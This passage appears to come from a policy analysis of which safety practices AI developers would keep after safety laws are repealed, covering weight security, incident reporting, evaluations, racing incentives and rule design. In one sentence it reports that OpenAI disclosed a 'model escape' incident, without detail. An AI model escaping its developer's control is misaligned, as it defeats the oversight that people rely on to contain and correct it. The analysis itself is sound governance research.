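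The main reason to expect security to last is that the developer itself would suffer from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, and its current controls cost $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. The controls reduce its expected losses by $80 million a year, which is more than they cost, so it keeps them with or without a law. Large customers and government buyers may also ask about security before they sign a contract.

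The same calculation gives a different answer for stronger protection. Suppose further controls would cut the annual chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%. They would cost the developer another $200 million a year and save it only $15 million. If a thief could do $20 billion of harm to other people, the controls would also save the public $300 million a year, but the developer has no financial reason to count that. So after a repeal, the developer is likely to keep its current protection but not pay for more, especially if stronger protection also requires help from the state.

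Non-enforcement should make little difference to how the developer guards its model weights, because the law was not its main reason for guarding them. This prediction is more likely to fail for controls that get in researchers' way. Workers remove machine guards that slow them down, and a research team in a hurry might ask for easier access to a model. The company could grant it without anyone outside noticing, so the lack of a scandal in the first year would only weakly support the prediction.

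### Incident reports to the state, which should mostly stop

Reporting an incident to a state office takes little staff time, which is a reason for the practice to last, but a report can also lead to an investigation. Suppose a report takes $50,000 worth of lawyers' and engineers' time and carries a 1% chance of an inquiry that would cost the company $10 million. The expected cost is then $150,000. If the goodwill it earns with officials is worth $20,000, the company needs a further incentive worth $130,000 to send it. A 13% chance of California's maximum fine of $1 million for not reporting would be enough. A repeal would remove that incentive, and nothing would replace it.

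Most of the benefit of reporting goes to others, such as rival developers who could fix the same weakness. Customers can't press for the reports, which are confidential, and a company can't send them if the office that receives them closes. Developers also have no earlier habit of reporting to return to, because the duty to report came with the laws.

The best evidence against this prediction is that OpenAI published an account of the model escape in September. A company may decide that openness is good for its reputation. But OpenAI was then under investigation for an earlier breach that another company already knew about, so staying silent was riskier than usual. After a repeal, developers would probably still disclose serious incidents that others might reveal, but they would have less reason to report near misses that only their own staff had seen.

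Losing those reports could matter a good deal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes how researchers have studied reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation as models for learning from AI accidents and near misses. It covers a proposal that developers decide in advance which kinds of event they will report. That would help when a reporting requirement isn't enforced, because a company's lawyers might still report an event that plainly meets the definition but leave out a doubtful one.

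### How AI developers differ from older industries

Published comparisons between AI and other industries are mostly about how to build a system of regulation, but the differences they identify also matter when regulation ends. *The Nuclear Analogy* finds that researchers are fairly optimistic that domestic AI rules can build on those for nuclear power and similar industries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also treats clinical research and aviation as useful models, but calls the analogies imperfect. AI capabilities change quickly, which makes an audit before release "a moving target", and experts disagree more about what to measure in AI systems than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

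Developers wrote frameworks voluntarily before the laws existed, so they evidently had their own reasons to, which favours persistence. But those reasons may have changed. Zhu found that Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and wrote in its list of changes that the adjustment was to match its regulatory obligations. This is one line in one company's document, but it suggests that a legal minimum can become the target. If so, the old voluntary practice may already be gone when the minimum is lifted.

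Having few firms helps as well. Journalists and researchers can follow every large developer, which would be impossible with 3,200 chemical sites.

Many employees also care about the dangers, although a company can limit how much outsiders hear from them. Lawfare describes the backlash in May 2024, when OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising it. The backlash helped build support for legal protection. Without that protection, an internal reporting channel may survive, but employees may feel less safe using it.

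Developers have recently seen a lifted rule return in another form. Seventeen months after President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, he signed an order on government review of powerful models before release. A draft proposed a 90-day review period, but the signed version cut it to 30 days after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A developer that disbanded its reporting team in 2025 might have needed it again fairly soon.

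Other differences make tests and delays more fragile than most of the older practices. A factory can use the same fence for 20 years, but a test that was hard for last year's model may be useless for the next one. Anthropic wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Passing is no longer strong evidence that a model's risk is low, but it doesn't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The nearest parallel among the doctors' tasks is the diabetic foot check, but doctors don't have to invent a new examination every year.

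Severe harms are also rare, so cutting tests can look safe for years, as it did at the chemical plants. Anthropic found that its uncertainty about biological risk weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Delay is probably where AI differs most from the older cases. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that race for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In an illustrative version with three companies, the period from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months in a race and 69 months under a common limit on research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the limit. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals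 slow down only partially.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then adjusted the model so that racing companies would choose that pace. The numbers are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that real companies are racing this hard. But it does explain why a company might keep its tests and drop its promise to pause, since the company still learns something from a test when rivals skip theirs, while a pause gives them a lead.

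The same pattern appeared in September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop models.

Together, these differences probably widen the gap in how well the parts of a framework persist. A voluntary start and close public attention do more to preserve documents and reports, which are easy to produce and easy to see, than to preserve tests that need constant rebuilding or delays that lose business to a rival.

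### What designers of rules could do

A legislature that expects its law to be temporary could make companies list every change to their frameworks. California requires a justification for a material change and the EU's code requires a changelog, but Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 64% of material changes from the company's own account. Zhu proposes that developers list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Customers and journalists would then notice sooner when a company dropped a promise.

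One objection to this duty is that companies might write vaguer promises to have fewer changes to report. Another is that the duty would end with the rest of the law. A public archive of every version would partly answer the second objection, because the record from before the repeal would remain. The archive would have to be independent of the companies. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers could no longer check its list of changes against those versions.

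Rules could also specify what outside testing involves. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They describe three levels of access, from questioning a model with little background information to examining its internal workings with full documentation. If a law set a level of access and a minimum testing time, customers and insurers could copy those terms into their contracts and keep using them after a repeal. But deeper access creates more chances for secrets to leak, and fixed terms could soon be out of date.

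Testers would also need to be trusted once the government was no longer involved. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Three of the measures it considers can't work under self-regulation, because nobody independent can vouch for the results. A legislature could set up a certifier funded by fees from the companies, which might let it survive a repeal. But the certifier may be lenient with companies it depends on for income, especially once they can stop paying.

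The White House accord may keep some audits going without a law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could notice if a company stopped its audits, but it could do little more than object unless it gains some power over the companies.

For practices that need state help, the simplest measure is to keep the service open after the duty ends. A government could continue to receive incident reports and advise on weight security, which would avoid what happened to the watchlist checks. But a government that has just repealed a safety law may not want to pay for this, and the companies that use the service voluntarily would probably be the careful ones.

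Courts could keep some pressure on AI developers after regulators withdraw. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power for ways to hold developers responsible for severe harm. A liability law can stay in force after a safety law is repealed, but the threat of a lawsuit is weak when the harm could cost more than the company can pay. *Catastrophic Liability* also warns against superficial adherence to fixed procedures, which companies might settle for if courts accepted a completed checklist as a defence.

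Legislators could also let an agency update the duties, so that companies don't have to keep running tests that no longer measure anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that Congress could otherwise lock in a standard that can't keep up with the technology. Practices that staff still find useful should be easier to keep after a repeal. But an agency that can tighten the rules can usually loosen them too, and doing so would attract less public attention than a vote in Congress.

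None of these measures does much to preserve promises to delay a model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that developers work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Shared research could shorten delays by making safeguards ready sooner. But an agreement to hold back models could break competition law, and it would not bind a company that refused to join. A legislature that wants developers to wait for adequate safeguards probably has to keep a rule in force for all of them, and even that would not cover developers in countries without such a rule.
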